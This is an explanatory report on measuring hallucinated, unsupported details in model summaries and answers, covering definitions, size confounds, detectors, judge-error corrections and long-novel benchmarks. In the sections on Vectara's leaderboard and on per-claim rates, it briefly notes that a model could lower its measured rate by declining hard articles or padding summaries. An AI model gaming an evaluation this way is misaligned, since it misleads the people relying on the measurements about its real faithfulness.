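# How model size affects unsupported details in long-context summarisation and question answering

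## What counts as an unsupported detail, and what model size means

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. Two of its most common uses are summarising documents and answering questions about them, and these documents range from news items to contracts of several hundred pages. The output is usually fluent, but it sometimes contains details that the document does not support, such as a wrong date or a cause that nobody mentioned. Researchers generally call these details hallucinations, and some models produce them more often than others. Developers sell models in several sizes, and the larger ones cost more to run, so it matters whether they keep more closely to the document. This is hard to determine because researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination and developers often do not disclose the size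 of their models.

Take an invented news item, and suppose that everything in it is accurate:

> The port authority in Bergen closed two of its five ferry piers on Monday after inspectors found rust in the steel supports. Repairs will take six weeks. Until then, boats to Stavanger will leave from the north pier.

Four models might summarise it as follows.

| Summary | Faithful to the passage? | True? |
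|---|---|---|
| Bergen has closed two of its five ferry piers because of rust. | Yes | Yes |
| Bergen has closed all five of its ferry piers because of rust. | No, it contradicts the passage | No |
| Bergen, the capital of Norway, has closed two of its five ferry piers because of rust. | No, it adds a detail | No, the capital is Oslo |
| Bergen, on Norway's west coast, has closed two of its five ferry piers because of rust. | No, it adds a detail | Yes |

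Faithfulness is agreement with the source, meaning the document that the user gives the model to rely on, even if that document is wrong. Factuality is agreement with the world. "On Norway's west coast" is factual but unfaithful, because the passage doesn't give Bergen's location. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a collection of model-written summaries with human labels, gives the hypothetical example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary that repeats the statement is faithful but false, while "water is odorless" is a hallucination, though true.

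An unsupported detail is a specific statement in the output that the source neither states nor implies, including one that contradicts the source. The wrong number of piers, the capital and the west coast are all examples. The term doesn't cover paraphrases or anything a reader can infer from the document. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), where much of this vocabulary comes from, also excludes both.

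Researchers usually sort unsupported details into intrinsic errors, which contradict the source ("all five"), and extrinsic errors, which add something the source cannot confirm (both descriptions of Bergen). The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses these definitions, which have become standard. Other papers define the terms differently, so their results are easy to miscompare. Maynez and colleagues call an error intrinsic when the summary misuses material from the document, even if nothing in the document contradicts the result. In one of their examples, a summary describes the politician Zac Goldsmith as a "former London mayoral candidate" when the article does not confirm the "former". *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Meta, extends "intrinsic" to anything the input does not support and uses "extrinsic" for output that conflicts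 with the model's training data. The detail about the west coast of Norway, which is extrinsic under the survey's definitions, would therefore count as intrinsic in HalluLens.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace such disagreements to choices that test designers leave unstated. They argue that every test assumes a set of facts that count as true, a view of those facts that the model is given, and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict. For example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might well mark this reply as a hallucination while a researcher who tests general knowledge might not, and both would be applying a sensible rule.

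Their formal definition gives every claim in an output the value true, false or unknown, and an output counts as hallucinated if at least one claim is false. Suppose a summary of the Bergen item put the cost of the repairs at two million euros. The figure is an unsupported detail because the passage doesn't confirm it, but the claim seems unknown rather than false because the passage doesn't refute it either. It becomes false if one treats the passage as a complete account, as Liu and colleagues do in their summarisation example.

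Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus among researchers on whether a true addition should count as an error. They were inclined to accept such additions, since a good sports report draws on knowledge of the game, and a summary may reasonably do the same if the result is factual. There is still a decent argument for counting them as errors. "West coast" and "capital" both come from the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can state without a source. A reader who has only the summary cannot tell the correct addition from the wrong one, and few readers will check a source of several hundred pages.

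### Borderline cases

A summary of the Bergen item might also mention that three piers remain open. That number comes from subtraction and is right only if none of the three had already closed, which the passage doesn't include. Because of cases like this, Bao and colleagues gave their annotators more than a yes-or-no choice. Annotators could mark a stretch of a summary as questionable, benign or unwanted. A questionable stretch is not clearly a hallucination, and people may disagree about it. A benign stretch is clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so a reader would accept or welcome it. The detail that Bergen is on Norway's west coast would be benign. Any other clear hallucination is unwanted, and is either intrinsic or extrinsic. In this scheme, an extrinsic error must be untrue as well as absent from the passage.

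An earlier version of *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes examples of each label. Changing a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes to "almost 3 hours" is labelled questionable. Writing "Joe Biden" where the passage has only "President Biden" is labelled benign. Changing "I ate the pizza" to "I tossed away the pizza" is labelled unwanted and intrinsic.

Two of the longer examples seem to be labelled inconsistently. One source describes *Finding Dory* by its director and screenwriters without calling it a film. The summary calls it a film, and this addition is labelled benign. Another source, dated February 2020, reports 77,984 confirmed cases across China and more than two dozen other countries. The summary calls them cases "of the disease", and this addition is labelled unwanted and extrinsic, on the grounds that nobody can infer it with certainty. In both summaries the model added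 a detail that almost any reader would have assumed, so the opposite pair of labels would be easy to defend.

The annotators also agreed less when "benign" and "questionable" summaries were included. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.749 for summaries that were either consistent with the passage or unwanted. It fell to 0.582 when "questionable" became a separate class and "benign" was grouped with "consistent". These figures were measured after a round of discussion, before which agreement on some batches was as low as 0. Most of the eleven annotators were specialists in the subject, but the researchers had picked hard cases on which automatic detectors disagreed. Annotators would probably agree more on ordinary summaries.

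A hallucination rate is the share of summaries or answers that a human annotator or a detector flags as containing at least one unsupported detail. A detector is a model or procedure that labels an output, or a single claim in it, as supported or unsupported. The rate for the same set of summaries is higher if questionable and benign details count as well as unwanted ones.

Question answering allows a more direct test. A tester can ask which pier the Stavanger boats use, which the Bergen passage answers, and what the repairs will cost, which it doesn't. Grounding accuracy is the share of questions with an answer in the source that a model answers correctly. The fabrication rate is the share of questions with no answer in the source that the model answers anyway. A tester needs both numbers, because a model that declined every question would be useless but have a fabrication rate of zero.

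### Parameters, tokens and training

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Bao and colleagues estimate that 380 English words make roughly 494 tokens, or about 1.3 tokens a word, though model families split text somewhat differently. The context length is the number of tokens in one request, including the source and the instructions. The context window is the largest context length that a model officially accepts. Late-2026 windows can be very large. *Muse Spark Open is Meta's answer to Qwen, GLM, and Kimi* (gen-ai.news, 2026) gives a window of one million tokens for Muse Spark Open.

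Model size usually means the parameter count, the number of learned weights in the model. Published counts run from tens of millions to about a trillion. The French developer Mistral released a model at the top of that range, Large 4, in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

Comparisons of model size depend on whether the parameter count includes the embedding, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers and back. In small models, this table makes up much of the total. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), who introduced the Pythia research models, recommend leaving it out of most analyses. Their smallest model has 70 million parameters in total but only 19 million outside the embedding, while their largest has 12 billion in total and 11.3 billion outside it. The largest is therefore about 170 times the size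 of the smallest with the embedding included, and about 600 times with it left out.

A mixture-of-experts model has two relevant sizes, the total number of parameters and the number used for each token, called the active parameters. In an ordinary, "dense" model, every token passes through all the weights of each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces one block of the layer, the feed-forward network, with many parallel copies called experts. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes the output of such a layer as a weighted sum. A small component called the router scores every expert for each token, a fixed number of top scorers process the token, and the layer adds up their results, giving more weight to higher scorers. If the router picked experts 3 and 8 and gave them shares of 0.7 and 0.3, the output would be 0.7 times the result of expert 3 plus 0.3 times the result of expert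 8. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), computation per token grows with the active count, while the capacity to store knowledge grows with the total, and the whole model must still fit in memory.

The largest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them per token, because each of its expert layers activates 8 of its 128 experts. The same family includes a dense model, which uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token. The dense model is therefore smaller by total parameters but larger by active parameters, and it is not obvious which count should matter for faithfulness.

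Training usually proceeds in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) gives a figure of 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate example outputs, such as good answers to instructions. Next, preference optimisation uses pairs of outputs, one preferred over the other, to shift the model towards the preferred kind. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, learns directly from these pairs. Some developers, including the Qwen Team, instead train a separate reward model on human preferences, then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model until its outputs score well.

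### Why size is hard to isolate

Suppose a tester gives the same long report to a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, and one of them invents fewer details. This result would provide very little evidence about the effect of size. One model is nearly nine times as large as the other, but they also come from different companies, which chose different training data and tuning. They differ in age too. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates Llama 3 to April 2024 and Qwen3 to April 2025.

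Testers do not know the size of many leading models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers that no longer disclose parameter counts for some of their most resource-intensive systems. Studies of size therefore rely on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can count, but outside researchers cannot correct for differences in training data that developers have not described. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open-weight models appear in many experiments, averaged 30.

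Comparing several sizes within one release removes many of the differences other than size, because the models share a developer, a date and most of their pretraining data. But human labelling is expensive, and Bao and colleagues wanted to cover many families, so they included only one such pair, Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters.

Models within a single release can also differ in context window and training, as well as size. Qwen3 comes in six dense sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and two mixture-of-experts sizes. The two smallest models have context windows of about 32,000 tokens and the rest about 128,000, so a 60,000-token contract fits the 4-billion model but not the 1.7-billion one. The 32-billion and 235-billion models went through the full sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which included a reward meant to reduce hallucination when the model answers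 from retrieved documents. The dense models of 14 billion and below, and the smaller mixture-of-experts model, learned mainly by distillation, which means imitating the outputs of the larger ones. If the 32-billion model proved more faithful than the 14-billion one, either the extra parameters or the different training could explain the result equally well.

The Pythia models offer the cleanest comparison between sizes because they avoid nearly all of these problems. Biderman and colleagues trained eight sizes on the same public data in the same order, with a consistent design. But they trained them on sequences of 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,600 words, so the models are of little use for studying long documents.

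Comparing different releases at the same size separates the effects of training from those of size. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 both include a dense 32-billion-parameter model. The Qwen Team pretrained the newer one on twice as many tokens and tuned it differently, so a difference in faithfulness between the two cannot come from the parameter count. If that difference were as large as the one between Qwen3's 8-billion and 32-billion models, a buyer would have as much reason to consider the release date as the size.

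## How unsupported details in a summary are detected and counted

Comparing models' rates of unsupported details requires labels for hundreds of summaries from each model. People label slowly and often disagree, so most published hallucination rates come from automatic detectors, which also make mistakes. The rate also depends on whether the tester counts whole summaries or single claims. The choice of labelling method or counting unit can change a model's reported rate by more than the difference between two competing models.

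### Human annotation

Bao and colleagues built FaithBench from 75 short passages, about half of them between 106 and 380 words long. Ten models each summarised every passage, producing 750 summaries. Annotators compared each summary with its passage, marked every stretch that looked unsupported, labelled it questionable, benign or unwanted, and usually noted the reason. Models rephrase so freely that searching for matching words often fails, so the annotators used a tool that highlighted sentences in the passage with a similar meaning. At least two people annotated each summary independently before discussing their disagreements. Each summary then received the worst label that any annotator had given to any part of it.

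The results depend heavily on which labels count. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third place among the ten models when only unwanted details counted, with 48% of its summaries affected, but came seventh, at 83%, when questionable and benign details counted too. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did worse than the 70-billion one by 4 summaries out of 75 (5 percentage points) on unwanted details alone, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap grew to 9 summaries (12 points) when questionable details also counted.

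Annotators also miss errors, especially in long sources. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIVIA+, a set of model-written answers to questions about supplied documents, some of them 94,000 characters long. The 18 annotators who labelled it had two rounds of training, but a single annotator was right only about 77% of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. For the first third of the data, the researchers therefore started with two annotators and added two more, then another two, if there was still no clear majority.

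People who give one label to a whole summary also seem to be more lenient than the strict definition of faithfulness, under which one unsupported sentence makes the summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five language models label each sentence in four existing collections of summaries, then checked whether the human label for the whole summary was closer to the worst sentence label or to the average. The average was closer for all five models on two of the collections, and for three of the five on the other two.

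Mistaken sentence labels explain part of this, because a single one changes the worst score much more than the average. So Zhang and colleagues also had a person check 78 sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries that humans had passed, and 61 were unfaithful. Such leniency by human raters probably helps long summaries most, because one bad sentence matters less among ten than among three.

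*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in two older collections of news summaries. Two reviewers examined cases where GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed with the original human label. When the models agreed with each other against the label, the reviewers sided with the models 71% of the time in one collection and 87% in the other. Both reviewers were co-authors and could read the models' reasons before deciding, so some of these reversals may reflect persuasive explanations rather than bad labels.

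### Checking claim by claim

A detector can easily overlook one wrong detail in an otherwise correct sentence. Many procedures therefore use a language model to rewrite each sentence of the summary as a list of short claims. The same model or a second one then compares each claim with the source. The tester either flags the summary if any claim is unsupported or reports the share of unsupported claims.

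For example, the summary "Bergen has closed all five of its ferry piers because of rust" might be split into two claims, "Bergen has closed all five of its ferry piers" and "Rust was the reason for the closure". The passage supports the second claim and contradicts the first, so the output also shows where the error is.

*CREDENCE* (2026) sets out four requirements for splitting a sentence into claims. Each claim should make at most one checkable assertion, and together the claims should cover the whole sentence, keep every named person or thing and avoid repetition. Models usually don't introduce new errors at this step. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims extracted from 15 responses and found only one that misstated the response. Another 13 were accurate but made no sense alone, for example because of an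 unexplained "he" or "it".

Splitting too little is a more serious problem. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports in an error analysis that the checker tended to accept compound claims when the evidence supported only part of them. If the Bergen sentence were left whole, a checker might find the closure and the rust in the passage and overlook the number of piers.

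Splitting a claim into smaller ones doesn't always improve fact-checking, even when the smaller claims are good. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting helped when each smaller claim came with its own matching evidence and the verdicts on those claims were reliable. When the evidence was coarse or the verdicts were unreliable, splitting made no difference or made fact-checking worse.

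### Entailment classifiers

A passage entails a statement if anyone who accepts the passage should also accept the statement. An entailment classifier is a model, usually small, trained on labelled examples to recognise this relation. The best-known classifier for summaries is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) from Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents. HHEM scores a summary against its source from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support). Vectara counts a summary as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5.

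Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* gives an example about the film *Boyhood*. The source describes the plot and names some of the actors, and the summary adds a director and two writers. The first version of HHEM scored this summary 0.98 and passed it, while version 2.1 scored it 0.26. Users can't tell from a single score which detail is unsupported, but the score is quick to compute. By Vectara's measurements, HHEM-2.1 takes 0.6 seconds to check a 4,096-token text on a consumer graphics card, while a claim-by-claim check with GPT-4 can take 35 seconds.

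Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate. Because a model could lower its rate by declining to summarise difficult articles, Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarised.

The main weakness of these classifiers is that they may work badly on unfamiliar material. The usual measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad summaries caught and the share of good ones passed. Guessing or flagging everything scores 50%. In *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026), HHEM scored 72% on RAGTruth, a collection of human-labelled model responses, but 51% on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings. Vectara had trained the open version of HHEM-2.1 partly on RAGTruth, which probably explains some of the difference, though company filings may simply be harder.

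### Language-model judges

A general-purpose language model can also act as the detector. The tester gives it the source and the summary and asks whether the source supports the summary. This requires no special training, but the results vary with the prompt and the model. Bao and colleagues found that GPT-4o did worse on FaithBench when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning than with a simpler prompt, and suggested that the reasoning steps had led it to wrong verdicts.

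Models trained to reason before they answer seem to be better at detecting unsupported details. In *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), turning on DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning mode raised its average score across twelve detection tasks from 76.8 to 84.4. Si, Wang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter detector that beat GPT-5.2 on average, so a good detector need not be large.

FaithJudge, described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), gives the judge more help by putting human-annotated examples in its prompt. Every FaithBench passage has ten annotated summaries. To assess one of them, FaithJudge includes the other nine in the prompt, with the text that annotators marked and the labels they gave it. These examples show which mistakes other models made on the same passage and what annotators counted as a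 mistake.

The table compares balanced accuracy on FaithBench, in per cent. The two studies scored the detectors differently. Bao and colleagues used all 750 summaries and counted questionable ones as bad and benign ones as good. Tamber and colleagues left out both groups, which removed most of the disputed cases.

| Detector | All 750 summaries (Bao and colleagues) | 599 clearer cases (Tamber and colleagues) |
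|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summary | 52.0 | 52.6 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, claim by claim | not tested | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o, whole summary, better of two prompts | 56.2 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o, claim by claim | 62.3 | 65.3 |
| o3-mini, whole summary, better of two prompts | 58.9 | 68.8 |
| FaithJudge with o3-mini | not tested | 84.0 |

These scores are lower than they would be on ordinary summaries, because FaithBench consists of hard cases, and HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o were among the detectors that the researchers used to pick them. Splitting the summary into claims helped HHEM a lot on the clearer cases but did not help GPT-4o. Across the four collections that Tamber and colleagues tested, GPT-4o scored 77.4% on whole summaries and 73.0% when they were split into claims.

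FaithJudge is the most accurate detector in the table. It caught 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted details and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones. It was much less reliable on the cases left out of the table, flagging 38 of 67 questionable summaries and 34 of 84 benign ones. It also needs human annotations of other summaries of the same source, so a tester can use it to compare new models on passages that already have annotations, but a company cannot use it to check the summary of a new contract.

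FaithJudge's counts still depend on which model is the judge. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same 511 responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 511 from o3-mini. With o3-mini as the judge, Gemini had 52 bad responses and o3-mini had 64. With Gemini as the judge, the counts were 31 and 29, and with Llama 4 Maverick they were 71 and 94. o3-mini therefore had 12 more bad responses than Gemini under the first judge, 2 fewer under the second, and 23 more under the third.

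### Detector tests from 2026

The FaithBench results involve judges from 2024 and early 2025, but detectors still make many mistakes in more recent tests. Chen and colleagues tested detectors on TRIVIA+, which covers question answering, not summaries. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of bad answers caught with the share of flags that are correct. The best detector, a plain prompt to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.694. It caught 82% of the bad answers, but 40% of its flags were false alarms, and it did worse on long sources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an old model by 2026, so a current judge would probably score higher.

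A detector can look much better than this if the test contains planted errors. When Chen and colleagues trained one detector separately for each collection, it scored 0.996 on HaluEval, where a model had written wrong answers on request, but only 0.663 on the naturally occurring errors in TRIVIA+. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) suggest in *PARALLAX* that this is a general problem. They found that a simple measure of text similarity detected hallucinations almost perfectly on widely used benchmarks because of how those benchmarks were built. After they controlled for this, most of the established detection methods they tested did about as well as guessing.

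Testing one language model against labels from another is also risky. On TRIVIA+, a judge with three worked examples in its prompt scored 0.929 against labels from a language model but 0.692 against human labels.

### Why wordier models look worse

Because a single unsupported detail is enough to make a summary count as bad, longer summaries are at a disadvantage. Suppose that each claim is unsupported with probability q, independently of the others. A claim is then supported with probability 1 − q, and all n claims in a summary are supported with probability (1 − q)^n. The probability that the summary contains at least one unsupported claim is therefore

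1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, the chance that a summary contains at least one unsupported claim is about 10% for a summary of 10 claims and 26% for one of 30. Two models with the same error rate per claim could therefore differ by a factor of more than two and a half on this measure because one writes longer summaries. If the larger model in a family also writes longer summaries, this effect could hide a real reduction in its error rate per claim.

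Independence is a strong assumption because errors tend to cluster. A model that confuses two people in an article, for example, will probably get several claims about them wrong. If errors clustered completely, 1% of the 30-claim summaries would be wrong throughout and the rest would have no errors. If no summary contained more than one error, 30% of summaries would have an error. The formula's 26% is near the top of this range, so the formula probably overstates the effect of length.

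Measuring the share of claims that are unsupported, rather than the share of summaries that contain an unsupported claim, mostly removes the effect of summary length. However, a model can lower its rate per claim by padding the summary with obvious statements, and a reader who will act on the whole summary may care more about whether it contains any error. Vectara addresses length by telling models to stay under 20% of the source's length and by publishing each model's average summary length, but one model can still write several times as much as another.

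### How detector errors distort comparisons

Even with summaries of equal length, an imperfect detector makes the difference between two models look smaller. Let h be the true share of bad summaries, s the share of bad summaries that the detector catches, and c the share of good ones that it passes. The detector correctly flags s × h of all the summaries and wrongly flags (1 − c) × (1 − h), so the observed rate is

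s × h + (1 − c) × (1 − h).

A detector with s = 0.8 and c = 0.9 catches 80% of summaries that contain unsupported details and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. If a model's true rate is 5%, the detector correctly flags 4% of all its summaries and wrongly flags 9.5%, which gives an observed rate of 13.5%. If a second model's true rate is 15%, the detector correctly flags 12% and wrongly flags 8.5%, which gives 20.5%. The second model's true rate is three times the first's, but its observed rate is only about one and a half times as high. About 70% of the flags for the first model are false alarms.

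The formula also shows why the observed rate is hard to predict from balanced accuracy. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on 2,675 responses from RAGTruth. GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, had a balanced accuracy of about 82.6%, as did jev and Perplexity Decider. The latter two are decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to all three detectors' error rates.

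| Detector | Bad responses caught | Good responses passed | Observed rate if the true rate is 5% | Observed rate if the true rate is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 94.1% | 71.2% | 32% | 39% |
| jev | 79.4% | 85.6% | 18% | 24% |
| Perplexity Decider | 68.5% | 96.8% | 6% | 13% |

With any of these detectors, a true difference of 10 percentage points would be measured as about 6.5 points. But the same model could appear to have a hallucination rate of 6% or 32% depending on the detector, so rates from different detectors are not comparable. GPT-6 Sol gave its verdicts without explanations, and it might do better if it had to check each claim first.

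False alarms distort an error count most when errors are rare. Annotators in *HalluPeer* (2026) examined 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers and found hallucinations in 20 of them, or 1.7%. A detector trained for the task, based on Qwen3-32B, caught all 20 but flagged 272 reviews, or 23%. This still leaves an editor with far fewer reviews to read, but 23% would be far too high as an estimate of the hallucination rate. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 of the 20 with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, so its total would have been close to the true number.

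A tester who knows s and c can correct for the judge's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends subtracting 1 − c from the observed rate and dividing the result by s + c − 1. In the first example, subtracting 10% from 13.5% leaves 3.5%, and dividing that by 0.7 gives the true rate of 5%.

In practice, the tester has to estimate s and c from summaries that humans have also labelled, and small samples give poor estimates. By Lee and colleagues' formula, 100 good and 100 bad labelled summaries would leave that 5% uncertain by about 8 percentage points in either direction, however many summaries the detector scored. The difference between two models is easier to estimate because the false-alarm term cancels out. Dividing the observed gap of 7 points by 0.7 gives the true gap of 10.

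This shortcut works only if the detector makes the same errors on both models' output, and it often doesn't. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge exam answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, s + c − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. On one of the two subjects Fiedler examined, a correction that assumed equal errors ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. Fiedler tested exam answers, but Tamber and colleagues saw something similar in summaries, where FaithJudge flagged too few of those from Command-R, Mistral and Qwen.

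Summary length is one likely cause of unequal errors. If a claim-by-claim detector wrongly rejected 2% of supported claims, again independently, it would flag 18% of fully supported summaries with 10 claims and 45% of those with 30. A tester who compares a model that writes short summaries with one that writes long summaries therefore needs human labels for both.

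## Keeping the measurement valid as the source gets longer

Suppose a tester finds unsupported details in 5% of a model's summaries of 4,000-token news reports and in 15% of its summaries of 100,000-token novels. The model may well be less faithful when the source is long, but the gap could also arise because novels differ from news reports in other ways, or because the detector works worse on novels. A fair comparison has to keep the kind of material and the detector's error rates about the same at every length, which is difficult.

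### Why long sources are hard to check

Many detectors cannot process a long source all at once. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) examined six widely used detectors, most of which work only on short texts. One of them, MiniCheck-7B, has a 32,000-token window, which is large for a classifier but holds only about a third of a typical novel. When a source is too long for the detector, the tester must choose which passages to give it, and a bad choice can make a correct claim look unsupported.

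Human checking gets more expensive as the source gets longer because someone has to read all of it first. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) reduced this cost by hiring people who had already read the recent novels being summarised for pleasure. An annotator still needed about 11 hours to check five summaries of one book. Checking all 3,158 claims, from 130 summaries of 26 books, cost $5,200, or $40 a summary.

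The evidence for a claim may also be scattered across the book. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) had readers of 67 novels write 1,001 pairs of claims, known as NoCha. Each pair has a true claim and a false one about the same event or character. Annotators judged how much of the book was needed to check each pair in a sample of 121. One or two sentences were enough for 12% of the pairs and a longer passage for 40%, but 48% required reasoning over the whole book.

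In the NoCha benchmark, a model reads a novel and decides whether a single claim about it is true, which is the same job a claim-by-claim detector does. The model gets credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly, so guessing scores 25%. Six commercial models averaged 60% on pairs that depended on a sentence or two and 42% on pairs that depended on the whole book. Other people who had read the same novels gave the expected label to 97% of the single claims they checked.

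A tester can easily mistake an effect of genre for an effect of length. The same six models scored 56% on historical novels, 47% on contemporary ones and 39% on speculative fiction, such as fantasy. The speculative novels were the longest, at 148,000 tokens on average, but length alone doesn't explain the scores. The models did worse on the contemporary novels than on the historical ones, even though the contemporary novels were the shortest, at 115,000 tokens. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models find realistic settings easier because they can draw on what they already know about the world.

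Kim and colleagues also tested whether a language model could replace their readers. They used 723 claims from seven books, 69 of them unfaithful. The best detector, Claude 3 Opus with the entire book in its prompt, had an F1 score of 0.58 on the unfaithful claims. Flagging every claim as unfaithful would have scored about 0.17, so the detector was useful but far from reliable. Models have improved since. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports that the best score on NoCha rose from 56% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 to 67% for o1-preview by early 2025.

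To produce claims about books more cheaply, Pham and colleagues had Claude condense 479 out-of-copyright novels, chapter by chapter, into outlines about a tenth as long. Claude then wrote true and false claims from the outlines. Each claim cost about 5 cents, compared with $1.70 for a human-written one. In a manual check, 83% of the claims were free of problems such as wrong labels, duplicates and references to the wrong chapter, compared with 27% when Claude wrote claims directly from the full text.

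These claims are probably easier to check than human-written ones. Training on them raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 28% to 76% on new claims of the same kind, but only from 17% to 32% on the human-written claims in NoCha. Pham and colleagues think the gain on NoCha was smaller because human readers write about details that an outline leaves out. In a later paper, *Too Long, Didn't Model*, Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues say that earlier tests based on novels were small because human labels are expensive. They draw on computational literary analysis to build a test of plot summary and other skills.

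### LongNovel

The most direct evidence on how source length affects detectors comes from *LongNovel* (2026), a test with sources of about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 100,000 tokens. It draws on 29 Chinese novels and BookSum, a set of English book chapters, all with human-written summaries of each short section or chapter. It joins consecutive sections until the text reaches the target length. Because all four lengths come from the same body of literature, genre should vary much less across them than it would between news reports and novels.

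The test set has 600 summaries, 200 at each of the two shorter lengths and 100 at each of the two longer ones. Half the summaries at every length are good and half are bad. They come from three places:

- Gemini 3 Pro condensed the human-written section summaries into one good summary of the whole source.
- Other models rewrote human-written summaries to plant errors in them.
- GLM-4-9B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o wrote summaries from scratch. Two more models scored these, and a third gave the final verdict.

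Seven of the eight types of error misstate something in the source: a person or other entity, a number, a relationship, an event, the order of events, a cause, or whether something is true. For example, one bad summary of *Sense and Sensibility* has Elinor attached to Robert Ferrars instead of Edward, and has Fanny persuading her husband to be generous to his sisters, when in the novel she talks him out of it. The eighth type is an invented event.

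Two researchers checked 204 of the 600 summaries, comparing each bad one with a good counterpart, and reached an agreement score of 0.90. The other labels depend on the models' verdicts or on how the summary was made. The standard is also looser than "no unsupported details", because a summary counts as good if it scores 3 or more for consistency on a scale of 0 to 5.

Detectors received the full source followed by the summary, which they scored on the same scale. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of good summaries the detector passed, then the percentage of bad ones it caught. "Trained" means the researchers fine-tuned the model on separate *LongNovel* examples.

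| Detector | 16k | 32k | 64k | 100k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B-chat | 86 / 15 | 90 / 12 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 98 / 2 | 77 / 1 | 82 / 2 | 62 / 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41 / 64 | 10 / 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97 / 16 | 80 / 41 | 76 / 31 | 78 / 18 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 97 / 57 | 91 / 63 | 98 / 62 | 98 / 54 |
| Qwen3-32B | 98 / 20 | 85 / 30 | 92 / 27 | 84 / 32 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 95 / 60 | 96 / 63 | 96 / 54 | 94 / 50 |
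| DeepSeek-V3 | 93 / 58 | 95 / 52 | 98 / 38 | 98 / 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96 / 59 | 93 / 54 | 98 / 30 | 98 / 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84 / 73 | 75 / 87 | 82 / 84 | 84 / 82 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 76 / 75 | 61 / 72 | 62 / 74 | 66 / 68 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 80 / 77 | 80 / 74 | 82 / 80 | 70 / 78 |

GLM-4-9B-chat passed every summary at 64k, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two numbers in a cell, is 50%. Ordinary accuracy would hide this failure in a collection where most summaries are good. If 95% were good, a detector that passed everything would be right 95% of the time.

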